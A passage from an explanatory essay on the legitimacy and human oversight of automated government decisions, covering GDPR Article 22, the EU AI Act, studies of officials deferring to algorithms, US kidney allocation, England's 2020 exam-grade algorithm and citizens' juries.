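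Approval and legitimacy can differ because people make mistakes about who deserves power. Enron had a good reputation until the public learned of its misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep its workings secret. They still see a practical use for public approval, since institutions that need it can be pressured to behave better.

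Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against treating accuracy as a source of legitimacy. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may hold power from how that person may use it and for what ends. For example, Magistrate Smith is entitled to set your bail and Joe isn't. If Joe were better at predicting who comes to court, that would be a reason to appoint him, but it wouldn't by itself entitle him to release prisoners. Stone and Mittelstadt think that Calo and Citron, who tied an agency's legitimacy to its expertise, confuse the two matters.

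Not every new program needs its own justification. An agency with a lawful power to issue permits may already have all the authority it needs. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for a fresh justification when automation brings in a new decision-maker, such as a company that designs a risk score, or changes the power of the existing one. They doubt that consent can often provide this justification, because people can't understand many of these systems or opt out of them. They are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorisation, but the Emirati cabinet can't provide it.

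An agent can have no more authority than the government that uses it. If Raz is right, an unelected government that serves people well might have considerable authority and could give some of it to an agent. Someone who thinks that only an elected government may rule will not consider an agent with a 1% error rate any more legitimate than one with an 8% error rate.

### A contented public without a vote

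If the agents arrive on time and nobody complains, that will be weaker evidence that they work well than it would be in a country where people can complain safely. In the earlier example, the benefits agency was 80% sure that its machine was good, and councils of claimants objected to 90% of bad machines and 45% of good ones. If a council that is free to object says nothing, the odds that the machine is good rise from 4:1 to 22:1. If fear silences nine in ten of the councils that would have objected, the odds rise only to about 4.2:1. Limits on the press and on protest are therefore a problem even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

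The contentment might be genuine. People would then have a service they liked, which is worth a lot, but if they came to dislike it, they could get rid of it only by persuading the cabinet.

An elected parliament might instead automate benefit claims even though 60% of voters tell pollsters that they want officials to decide. The parliament would have the authority to do this, just as it has the authority to raise an unpopular tax. Voters could elect a different parliament, but automation will rarely decide an election, and claimants are a small part of the electorate. Anyone who believes in a right to a human decision would say that the parliament had exceeded its authority, because such a right binds elected governments too. If there is no such right, the voters' complaint is that their representatives chose badly.

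Utilitarians do not value legitimacy for its own sake, but they have a reason to care who can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, the agency is 80% sure that its machine is good, and a bad machine would err in 20% of claims. Over five years, a good machine would make 20,000 fewer errors than the officials and a bad one 40,000 more. If nobody can force the agency to drop a bad machine, automation prevents 8,000 errors on average. If voters or courts can force it to restore the officials after a year, the average rises to 14,400. An unelected ruler who promptly corrected his own mistakes would do just as well, so how strongly this favours elections depends on how often unelected rulers do that.

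Voters can also lose control of a system because it works. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment about AI in taxation, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised respondents' trust but lowered their sense that citizens were in control. When the descriptions emphasized that people might be unable to understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or stop depending on it, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The paper calls the danger "failure-by-success", because early gains can hide a loss of control until it is difficult to undo. Respondents were reacting to descriptions and had not lived under such a system for years, so the experiment can't show how long the trust would last. But a government that measured only trust would have counted the efficient version as a success and missed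 that people felt less in control.

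## Laws that require a human in the decision

Most Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. The European Union has had a roughly similar law since 2018. Once a legislature has written the public's wish into law, an agency must keep a person involved even if its machine makes fewer errors, regardless of how much weight a utilitarian would give that wish.

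*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and official documents on the role of people when public bodies use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks governments adopted such policies partly because communities resisted being judged by machines. Protesters had carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". The policies often appeal to human rights and dignity, but they rarely cite evidence that human involvement protects either.

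### A decision, a check or an appeal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to have a machine alone make a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. It has three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
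3. The person explicitly consents.

This rule protects human decisions only by default. A benefits agency would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it can't automate its decisions on its own authority, but a parliament can allow it to. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, mentions a right to human intervention as one possible safeguard. That right is compulsory when the automation is based on a contract or consent, but legislators have more freedom to choose the safeguards when it is based on a law.

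The word "solely" in Article 22 also creates a loophole, since an agency could have an official click "approve" on every case and claim that a person decided. European data regulators have advised that token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But Green found no policy that defined precisely how much involvement is enough.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in February that the European Commission wanted to drop Article 22's general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among member states left that change out.

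Germany has a stricter rule for its own authorities. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act (a binding official decision in a particular case) only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Tax and social benefits have separate rules. A city might automate parking permits that depend only on an address, but not permits that depend on an official's view of someone's caring responsibilities. The rule therefore requires a human decision wherever there is a judgement to make, even if the stakes are low, but a law can permit full automation of high-stakes decisions that require no judgement.

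The EU's AI Act currently requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case.

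The EU's AI Act classes systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. But the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of false matches, only 16% get past both when they judge independently, but 40% still do when the second person trusts the first. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

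These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agency that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

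The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Parliament made the change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without a human if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

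### An experiment with and without a human in the loop

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether letting people adjust a machine's answers improves those answers. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each listing nine facts about a pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and could earn more for accurate predictions.

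Before each group of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles on any pupil, leaving only the label to distinguish them. The estimate became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it first.

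People who had to accept the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting people change the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their answers, but it also increased their average error by about 3%, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving everything, but they failed to focus their changes on the worst ones. They adjusted the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest. Their adjustments to these bad estimates were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

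The loss of accuracy was small, and participants corrected human estimates no more successfully than the model's, so the result doesn't show that people are especially bad at correcting machines. The participants had no expertise and no information about the pupils beyond what the model had. An official who has met a claimant may have information that the machine lacks, as Dane County's bail judge did.

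The participants still wanted a person involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova suggest that people either don't realise that human involvement can reduce accuracy or accept the lower accuracy.

A utilitarian might accept it too if the alternative is no machine, because officials at the imaginary benefits agency make fewer errors with the machine's advice than without it. However, the experiment is only weak evidence that having a human in the loop makes people more willing to accept a machine, because its participants were choosing an adviser for themselves and most preferred the model even when they couldn't correct it.

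### Officials who defer and officials who overrule

An official who checks the agency's machine has a difficult job because most of the machine's decisions are right. It decides 92,000 of 100,000 claims correctly and 8,000 wrongly. Suppose officials catch 2,600 of the wrong decisions, about a third, and mistakenly reverse 4,600 of the right ones, or 5%. The number of errors rises from 8,000 to 10,000. If they keep reversing 5% of the right decisions, they have to catch more than 4,600 of the wrong ones, well over half, to reduce the total number of errors.

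Officials can avoid harmful reversals by agreeing with the machine, but then they add nothing to the decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners it flags as dangerous do reoffend. The interface may encourage agreement, because staff see the tool's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without having to record their own judgement. The 96.8% figure may exaggerate the problem, though, because if most prisoners are obviously low-risk, staff could agree with the tool about nearly all of them without deferring to it.

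Dutch experiments found less deference to algorithms than many critics expect. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others a human expert. In three studies, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though they may have trusted both too much.

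In the second study, which involved 904 members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers think the childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before the civil servants were studied, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the protection may weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

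American bail judges often overrule risk scores, mainly to jail people whom the tool would release. Green cites research from several jurisdictions in which these overrides raised the number of people in jail. He also cites studies by Albright, by Cowgill, and by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As a result, introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention.

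It is harder to show that the overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The racial gap is stronger evidence against the judges because it is hard to justify, although judges do see facts that the score leaves out. Green also mentions a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

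Better design might help officials check machines. In an experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with no legal training made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone, and were marginally fairer than with the recommendation only.

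But a random number generator had produced the figures in the charts, so the participants weren't detecting bias in a real model. The charts may have just reminded them to be careful. That could still be useful, although a study of 48 volunteers can't show whether a parole board would stay careful after many warnings. Daish and colleagues also note that, in many recent studies, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone.

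### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green concludes that laws requiring a human in the loop offer a false sense of security. Legislatures allow algorithms they wouldn't trust to decide alone because a person will oversee them, but that person probably can't catch the algorithm's mistakes. Training doesn't solve this, since experiments have found automation bias even among people told to verify the machine's output. This is a serious problem for Article 14, which relies partly on people being aware of the bias.

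Green finds the same mistake in a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received it without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court needed to know whether it was good enough to do so.

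He also complains that oversight laws shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, the police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved criticism, but they had not made the decision to use the system.

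Green would replace these laws with what he calls institutional oversight:

1. Before it adopts an algorithm, an agency must show in writing that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, and that the decision doesn't need more discretion than it can provide.
2. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must test whether they can. It should experiment with ordinary people first and then with the staff themselves.
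3. The agency must publish its case, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it.
4. After the launch, the agency must keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, including whether they override it more often for some racial groups than for others.

Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

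Green's proposal would let an algorithm do most or all of the work where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. The proposal is close to the German rule but adds a test of quality. It would also have exposed Robodebt early if someone independent had read the government's written case.

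The vote is the weakest part. Councillors can decide whether they want a machine to judge benefit claims, but they can't find out its error rate by voting, and they may care little about claimants. Delay also does harm, because if the agency's machine is as good as it seems, each year spent on tests and hearings means 4,000 more errors. But the earlier calculation showed that some delay is justified if it allows a reliable trial.

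### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of a human check can reply that it matters even if it never improves a decision. Sele and Chugunova note that lawmakers want it to preserve human agency and accountability as well as catch errors. If an official has approved a refusal, the claimant knows whom to ask for reasons, a court can question that official, and the agency can't blame the computer.

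The reply is good when the official has time to read the file, can see how the machine reached its result and won't suffer for disagreeing with it, because she can then give her own reasons. Without those conditions, her name on the letter mostly hides who decided. If she has two minutes for each claim and her manager questions every override, she can be punished for a mistake, as the Detroit detective was, but she can't really explain it, and the people who set her workload aren't held responsible.

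An agency can have someone answer for its decisions without involving a person in every one. An appeals officer can answer for a particular case, and the claimant may find her more useful than someone who glanced at the file earlier, because the officer has to listen and can change the result.

### Three designs for the benefits agency

How appeals affect accuracy depends on who appeals. Suppose again that 6,000 of the machine's 8,000 errors are wrongful refusals and 2,000 are wrongful payments. A third of the wrongly refused claimants (2,000 people) appeal, as do 2,500 people whom the machine rightly refused. If officials decide 12% of the appeals in each group wrongly, they correct 1,760 refusals but approve 300 claims they should have rejected, which reduces the total number of errors from 8,000 to 6,540.

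| Design | Errors a year | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides every claim | 12,000 | A person considers each case and can give her own reasons |
| The machine decides, but an official may overrule it before the decision takes effect | 10,000 | A person can stop a mistake before it does harm |
| The machine decides and officials hear appeals | 6,540 | A refused claimant can put her case to a person |

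An agency could also add appeals to the other designs. If one in three wrongly refused claimants appealed against the officials' decisions, along with 2,500 others who had no good grounds, the officials' total would fall to about 11,100, which is still far more than the total for the machine with appeals.

Appeals can lead to fewer errors than either the machine alone or routine checks because claimants know things that the agency doesn't. In this example, 44% of the decisions that reach an appeals officer are wrong, compared with 8% of those that reach an official who checks everything. An appeals officer who is no more accurate than her colleagues still reduces errors as long as more than 12% of the decisions people appeal against are wrong. She also hears new evidence, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the facts that the model had already used. People can also value appeals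 when errors are rare, as the American job seekers did.

A serious flaw in the design is that 4,000 wrongly refused people never appeal. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that they can ask only after the decision has hurt them. The people who don't appeal may well be those who most need the money. Appeals also don't correct the machine. Robodebt kept sending demands even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected its method. An agency that relies on appeals therefore needs to make them easy, check a random sample of uncontested refusals, and change the machine when the same mistake keeps coming up.

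For claims decided under fixed rules, having officials hear appeals seems a better use of their time than having them approve every automated decision. Bail is different because a wrong decision does harm immediately. A man wrongly jailed by an automated decision can lose his job before anyone hears his appeal, so a person has to be able to hear him before the decision takes effect.

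## Kidney allocation in the United States and exam grades in England

In 1984 the US Congress passed a law close to the opposite of Article 22, ordering a national system that would use computers to match donated organs with patients. A formula has ranked Americans waiting for a kidney for more than 30 years, and the main public argument has been about what it should achieve. England's exam regulator used a formula to set grades in the summer of 2020 and dropped it within days of releasing the first results.

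David Robinson, who studies how governments use algorithms, wrote a book about how Americans redesigned the kidney allocation formula between 2004 and 2014. He found much to criticise and admire in the process, according to *Voices in the Code*, Stanford HAI's summary of the book.

### How the formula ranks patients

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and some 15,000 a year receive one from a dead donor. Meanwhile, many depend on dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood for about 12 hours a week. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the waiting list. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) set out the formula that took effect, with minor changes, in December 2014:

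1. Software scores a donated kidney's quality from facts about the donor, such as age, weight and cause of death, and puts it in one of four bands.
2. Each band has its own ordered list of patient groups. For the best fifth of kidneys, patients whose immune systems would attack almost any organ come first. Further down are people who once donated an organ themselves, then nearby children, then nearby adults with the longest expected survival.
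3. Points rank the patients within each group. A year of waiting earns one point and having been a living donor earns four.
4. The organisation that recovered the kidney must offer it to patients in that order.

A patient's doctors can turn down an offer, but they can't pass the kidney to another patient of their choice.

Expected survival depends on four facts: age, diabetes, years on dialysis and any earlier transplant. For someone over 25 with no diabetes and no earlier transplant, the score is

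0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

plus 0.130 if she hasn't started dialysis. A lower score means a longer expected life. A 40-year-old who has spent five years on dialysis scores 1.27, and a 50-year-old who hasn't started scores 1.31. In 2012 both were just inside the fifth of adults who get priority for the best kidneys. Practically nobody over 55 was.

The score is not very accurate. It reaches 0.693 on the scale where 0.5 is a coin toss, slightly below the New York bail model. OPTN acknowledged that the score often can't show which of two similar patients will live longer, so it used the score only to sort adults into two broad groups. Adding all the other available data would have raised the figure to only 0.71.

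### The plan to gain the most years of life

The previous formula relied mostly on waiting time. Older patients often received kidneys that would have outlasted them, while young patients received kidneys that soon failed, so these young patients had to rejoin the waiting list. "We are wasting hundreds of thousands of potential years of life," the transplant doctor Alan Leichtman told American Medical News (2011).

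The first plan for replacing it was close to pure utilitarianism. It would have estimated how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than on dialysis, and favoured those with the largest gain (Sun Journal, 2007). If a kidney would extend a 30-year-old's remaining life from 15 years to 35, and a 60-year-old's from 5 years to 13, the younger patient would gain 20 years and the older one 8. The younger patient would therefore get the kidney, even if the older one had waited far longer.

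In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors discussed the plan at a hotel in Dallas. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He argued there that the plan would punish him for looking after himself, because he would need a transplant only once he was too old to rank highly. His daughters had the same disease. In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson said the plan was abandoned after this meeting. OPTN's timeline shows that it was still under discussion at a second forum in January 2009, so Grawe's speech alone can't have ended it.

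Robinson raises another objection in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans, partly because African Americans have had worse access to medical care. A rule that favours the healthiest patients would penalise people for care they never received.

These are serious objections, but a young patient who dies waiting for a kidney can also reasonably complain of unfairness, because she has had fewer years of life than Grawe.

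OPTN's committee next considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Its chairman told KFF Health News in *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients* that the committee dropped the idea because the Department of Justice had objected that it could be illegal age discrimination. The rule that passed gives the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival priority for the best 20% of kidneys, and distributes most of the rest largely by waiting time. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps people whose doctors were slow to put them on the list.

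### What the compromise cost

The committee simulated each rule before choosing one. The table shows the results that its chairman, Friedewald (2013), presented in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*. Life-years are those gained from one year's transplants compared with the old formula.

| Rule | Life-years gained | Transplants going to patients aged 50 or over |
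|---|---|---|
| Most life-years, with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| Most life-years, without national sharing | 25,794 | 29% |
| Matching by age and expected survival | 15,223 | 46% |
| Matching by age | 14,044 | 45% |
| Matching by expected survival (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The adopted rule gains about a third as many life-years as the life-years plan without national sharing. The difference is 17,414 life-years annually, or more than one for every kidney transplanted. Friedewald, Samana and colleagues (2013), in *The Kidney Allocation System*, call this loss perhaps the biggest compromise in the new system and say it was made to preserve fairness for patients of all ages.

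If we treat access for older patients as a limit on the pursuit of life-years, tightening the limit meant sacrificing more life-years for each percentage point added to older patients' share. Moving from the life-years plan without national sharing to matching by age and survival lost about 620 life-years per point. The last step, to the adopted rule, lost about 1,140 per point. These figures are only rough estimates of the tradeoff because the rules also differ in other ways.

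Public opinion did not cause the whole loss. The last step accounts for 6,843 of the 17,414 life-years lost, and the committee took it because of a law against age discrimination. OPTN said it dropped the life-years plan partly because a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals wouldn't know whose medical tests to keep up to date. We can't tell from the figures how much of the remaining loss came from making the system fairer and how much came from making it more predictable.

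Critics said the compromise, too, discriminated by age, as Eidelson (2013) noted in the Yale Law Journal. Robinson describes the outcome as "earned, mutual acquiescence" and thinks the long debate partly wore people down. This is a fairly weak form of acceptance. Those who accepted the rule were also mostly patients and professionals who had followed the debate for years, and patients too ill or too poor to attend meetings had less influence.

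### Consent to a rule

The patients and doctors who argued over the formula changed its aim, but they did not ask for a person to choose who got each kidney.

In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more dying patients than he could treat. Doctors decided who could benefit medically, and a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, read those patients' anonymous files and chose which of them would be treated. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men who supported families. When the public found out, many people were outraged that the choice had been left to human discretion, and the committee shut down.

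Robinson calls allocation scores a "moral anesthetic" because they let doctors avoid saying that one patient's life matters more than another's. He thinks this is sometimes useful, since somebody has to get the kidney and no choice will be fair to everyone. The danger is that people forget the score contains a moral choice. In the kidney debate, the simulations made the choice hard to overlook, because anyone could see how many transplants older patients would lose.

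Consenting to a rule is therefore different from having a human in the loop. Patients had a say in how the formula would treat everyone, and OPTN's rules reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for patients, donors and their families. But no patient can argue her own case when a kidney becomes available. This arrangement suits kidneys better than it would many benefit claims, because a patient's age and years on dialysis are rarely disputed, whereas a claimant may have to explain why her payslips are missing. The imaginary benefits agency could ask claimants how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, but it would still need to hear appeals.

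### Changes since 2014

The public process won acceptance for the kidney formula, but during ten years of argument about age, people paid little attention to geography, which was one of the formula's worst faults. The system offered organs first within fixed local zones, and waiting times varied greatly between them. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther from the donor than she was. Within days, the network had to replace the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. The network made the same change for kidneys in 2021, with a circle of 250 nautical miles, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*.

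OPTN has since corrected how the formula treats race. In 2023 it required hospitals to adjust the waiting times of Black patients disadvantaged by a race-based medical equation. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study that linked this change to higher transplant rates for Black patients. In October 2024 OPTN stopped rating kidneys lower because the donor was Black.

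A newer problem is that staff increasingly ignore the formula's order. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that they gave 4,595 kidneys to patients out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. Staff can defend this when many hospitals have already refused a kidney, since an organ can't wait long. But the typical place at which they left the list fell from 393rd to 28th, so they often seem to give up on the order early.

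OPTN had been developing a single score to replace the separate patient groups. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, told it to pause that work until it had dealt with the bypassing, according to the agency's *A Year in Review*. Patients who spent a decade negotiating the order can fairly complain if staff then choose recipients by another method that nobody debated.

### The 2020 exam grades

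On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual is the exam regulator, and A levels are the exams, usually taken at 18, that decide who goes to which university. Its method for A levels worked roughly like this:

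1. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.
2. Exam boards looked at the grades that the school's earlier students had earned in the subject, normally over three years.
3. They adjusted that pattern if the 2020 students had done better or worse than their predecessors in exams at 16, and made further adjustments to keep national results steady.
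4. They gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In large classes, the teachers' own grades had no direct effect. Students in classes of five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and those in slightly larger classes received a mixture of the teachers' grades and the statistical model's.

Suppose 20 students take history at a school whose adjusted grade pattern is two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. Their teachers propose four As, seven Bs, seven Cs and two Ds. The students ranked third and fourth fall from A to B, and five others also lose a grade, although nobody has found fault with their work.

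Across England, the model lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%. Ofqual had reason to be stricter than the teachers, whose grades would have put about 38% of results at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with about 25% in 2019. The teachers' grades were almost certainly too generous on average, but nobody can say which were too high, because the exams never took place.

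The model was also poor at grading individuals. When Ofqual used it to reproduce the 2019 results, it matched students' actual grades only about 60% of the time in many A-level subjects, though most errors were of a single grade. The test overstated the model's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by their real exam marks.

Students received their results on 13 August. Some demonstrated against the algorithm outside the Department for Education in London, and the government dropped it on 17 August. Each student then received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains.

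The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", though it had done much of what his government asked. In a letter to Parliament a week before the results, Ofqual (2020) said that ministers had directed it to maintain standards as far as possible, and that A-level results would be about 2% higher than in 2019.

About 38% of the final A-level grades in 2020 were A or A*. The share rose to about 44% in 2021, when teachers set the grades again, and didn't return to near its 2019 level until 2023. The public accepted the teachers' grades, but they were inflated, and the harm from that is harder to measure than lost life-years. Students who had earned a B in 2019 had to compete with people who held an A but might have earned a B in an exam.

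Ofqual had five months to win acceptance for its formula, while OPTN took ten years. Ofqual received 12,623 responses to a consultation and published a film and a factsheet about the model, but it told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would release the precise details only on results days. Older kidney patients could see from a simulation what they stood to lose and argue against it, whereas most students learned how the formula affected them only when they opened their results.

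### A machine, a school's record or a lost grade

Students may not have been objecting to automation itself, although their chants suggest they were, and the teachers' grades they demanded were human judgements. A clerk could have done the calculation by hand. The final settlement also let students keep any grade that the model had raised, which is odd if the fault was that a machine had chosen it. In ordinary years, exam boards use statistics to help set the marks needed for each grade, and this causes no comparable protest.

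A better complaint was that the model judged students by their school's record. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A* in physics, even an excellent student there would have had great difficulty getting one. Many of the New York defendants whom the bail model rated riskiest could make a similar complaint, but that model at least used their own records. The rule for small classes made matters worse by letting private school students, who were more often in such classes, keep more of their teachers' generous grades. Human examiners who applied the same rules would have deserved the same criticism.

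Students may also have been angry simply because they lost a grade. Many lost a university place as a result, and students could compare their results with the grades their teachers had thought they deserved. The remedy removed the formula, the school's record and the lower grades together, so the end of the protests doesn't show which had mattered most. Ministers could have learned more by scaling down teacher grades in the same proportion at every school, without using any school's history. If students had protested just as loudly, the lost grades would have been the most likely cause.

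Dislike of machines has the least support of the three explanations. The use of a school's record is the strongest ground for complaint, and the protest was probably so large because so many students lost a grade.

Letting students appeal to a person might not have solved the problem. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that wealthier families would have appealed more often, and that appeals would not have corrected grades that were too high. He prefers regular audits of the whole system. An audit before the results came out could have shown that the model gave too many students the wrong grade, but not whether the physicist was one of them.

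### Two citizens' juries

Angry students and kidney patients have a lot at stake, and people who answer polls may have given the matter little thought. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear expert witnesses and deliberate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, and met for five days.

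The jurors chose between three automated systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
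|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Even so, 33 of the 36 chose an unexplained system for kidneys. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you've won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors still expected a doctor to give patients the news and answer their questions.

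In the criminal justice case, which involved predicting whether someone would reoffend, only 22% chose the most accurate system. Some jurors doubted that a machine could judge this at all. Others thought the data were biased, or that an explanation would help an offender change. The first two reasons are partly doubts about the stated accuracy, so the vote doesn't show that jurors would knowingly accept more errors to get an explanation.

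The comparison has other weaknesses. The health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the criminal justice witnesses were experts rather than people such a system had assessed. Thirty-six jurors are also too few to give precise percentages. And because all three systems were automated, the votes can't show how many jurors would have preferred a human decision-maker.

The kidney vote also did not cover whether a good match means the most years of life or an equal chance for a 60-year-old, which Americans had argued about for a decade. Jurors heard that one system matched patients more accurately, and one juror called it the fairest because it considered only how suitable the organ was. People may be happy to leave a calculation to a machine once they have agreed on its aim.

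The juries didn't discuss exam grades, but they did discuss a similar case, recruitment, where they wanted rejected applicants to get an explanation so that they could do better next time. Such an explanation would have been little use to the physicist. Even if she had understood that her school's past results had lowered her result by a grade, she would have had nothing to improve.

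## Whether public acceptance can be a constraint: the Happyville thought experiment

The committee that redesigned American kidney allocation gave up thousands of life-years for a rule that patients of every age could accept. Those patients understood what the rule would do. A public body's obligation is less clear when people demand something expensive because they are wrong about the facts. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) raises this problem by asking readers to imagine that they direct environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults.

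The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be the cause of the town's unusually high cancer rate. They insist on a very expensive treatment system, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for it. The director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. Several work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. None of the ten finds any sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They can't prove that it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations on it. The director has explained all this skilfully and often. But the residents distrust every government official, so they are still frightened and still want to pay.

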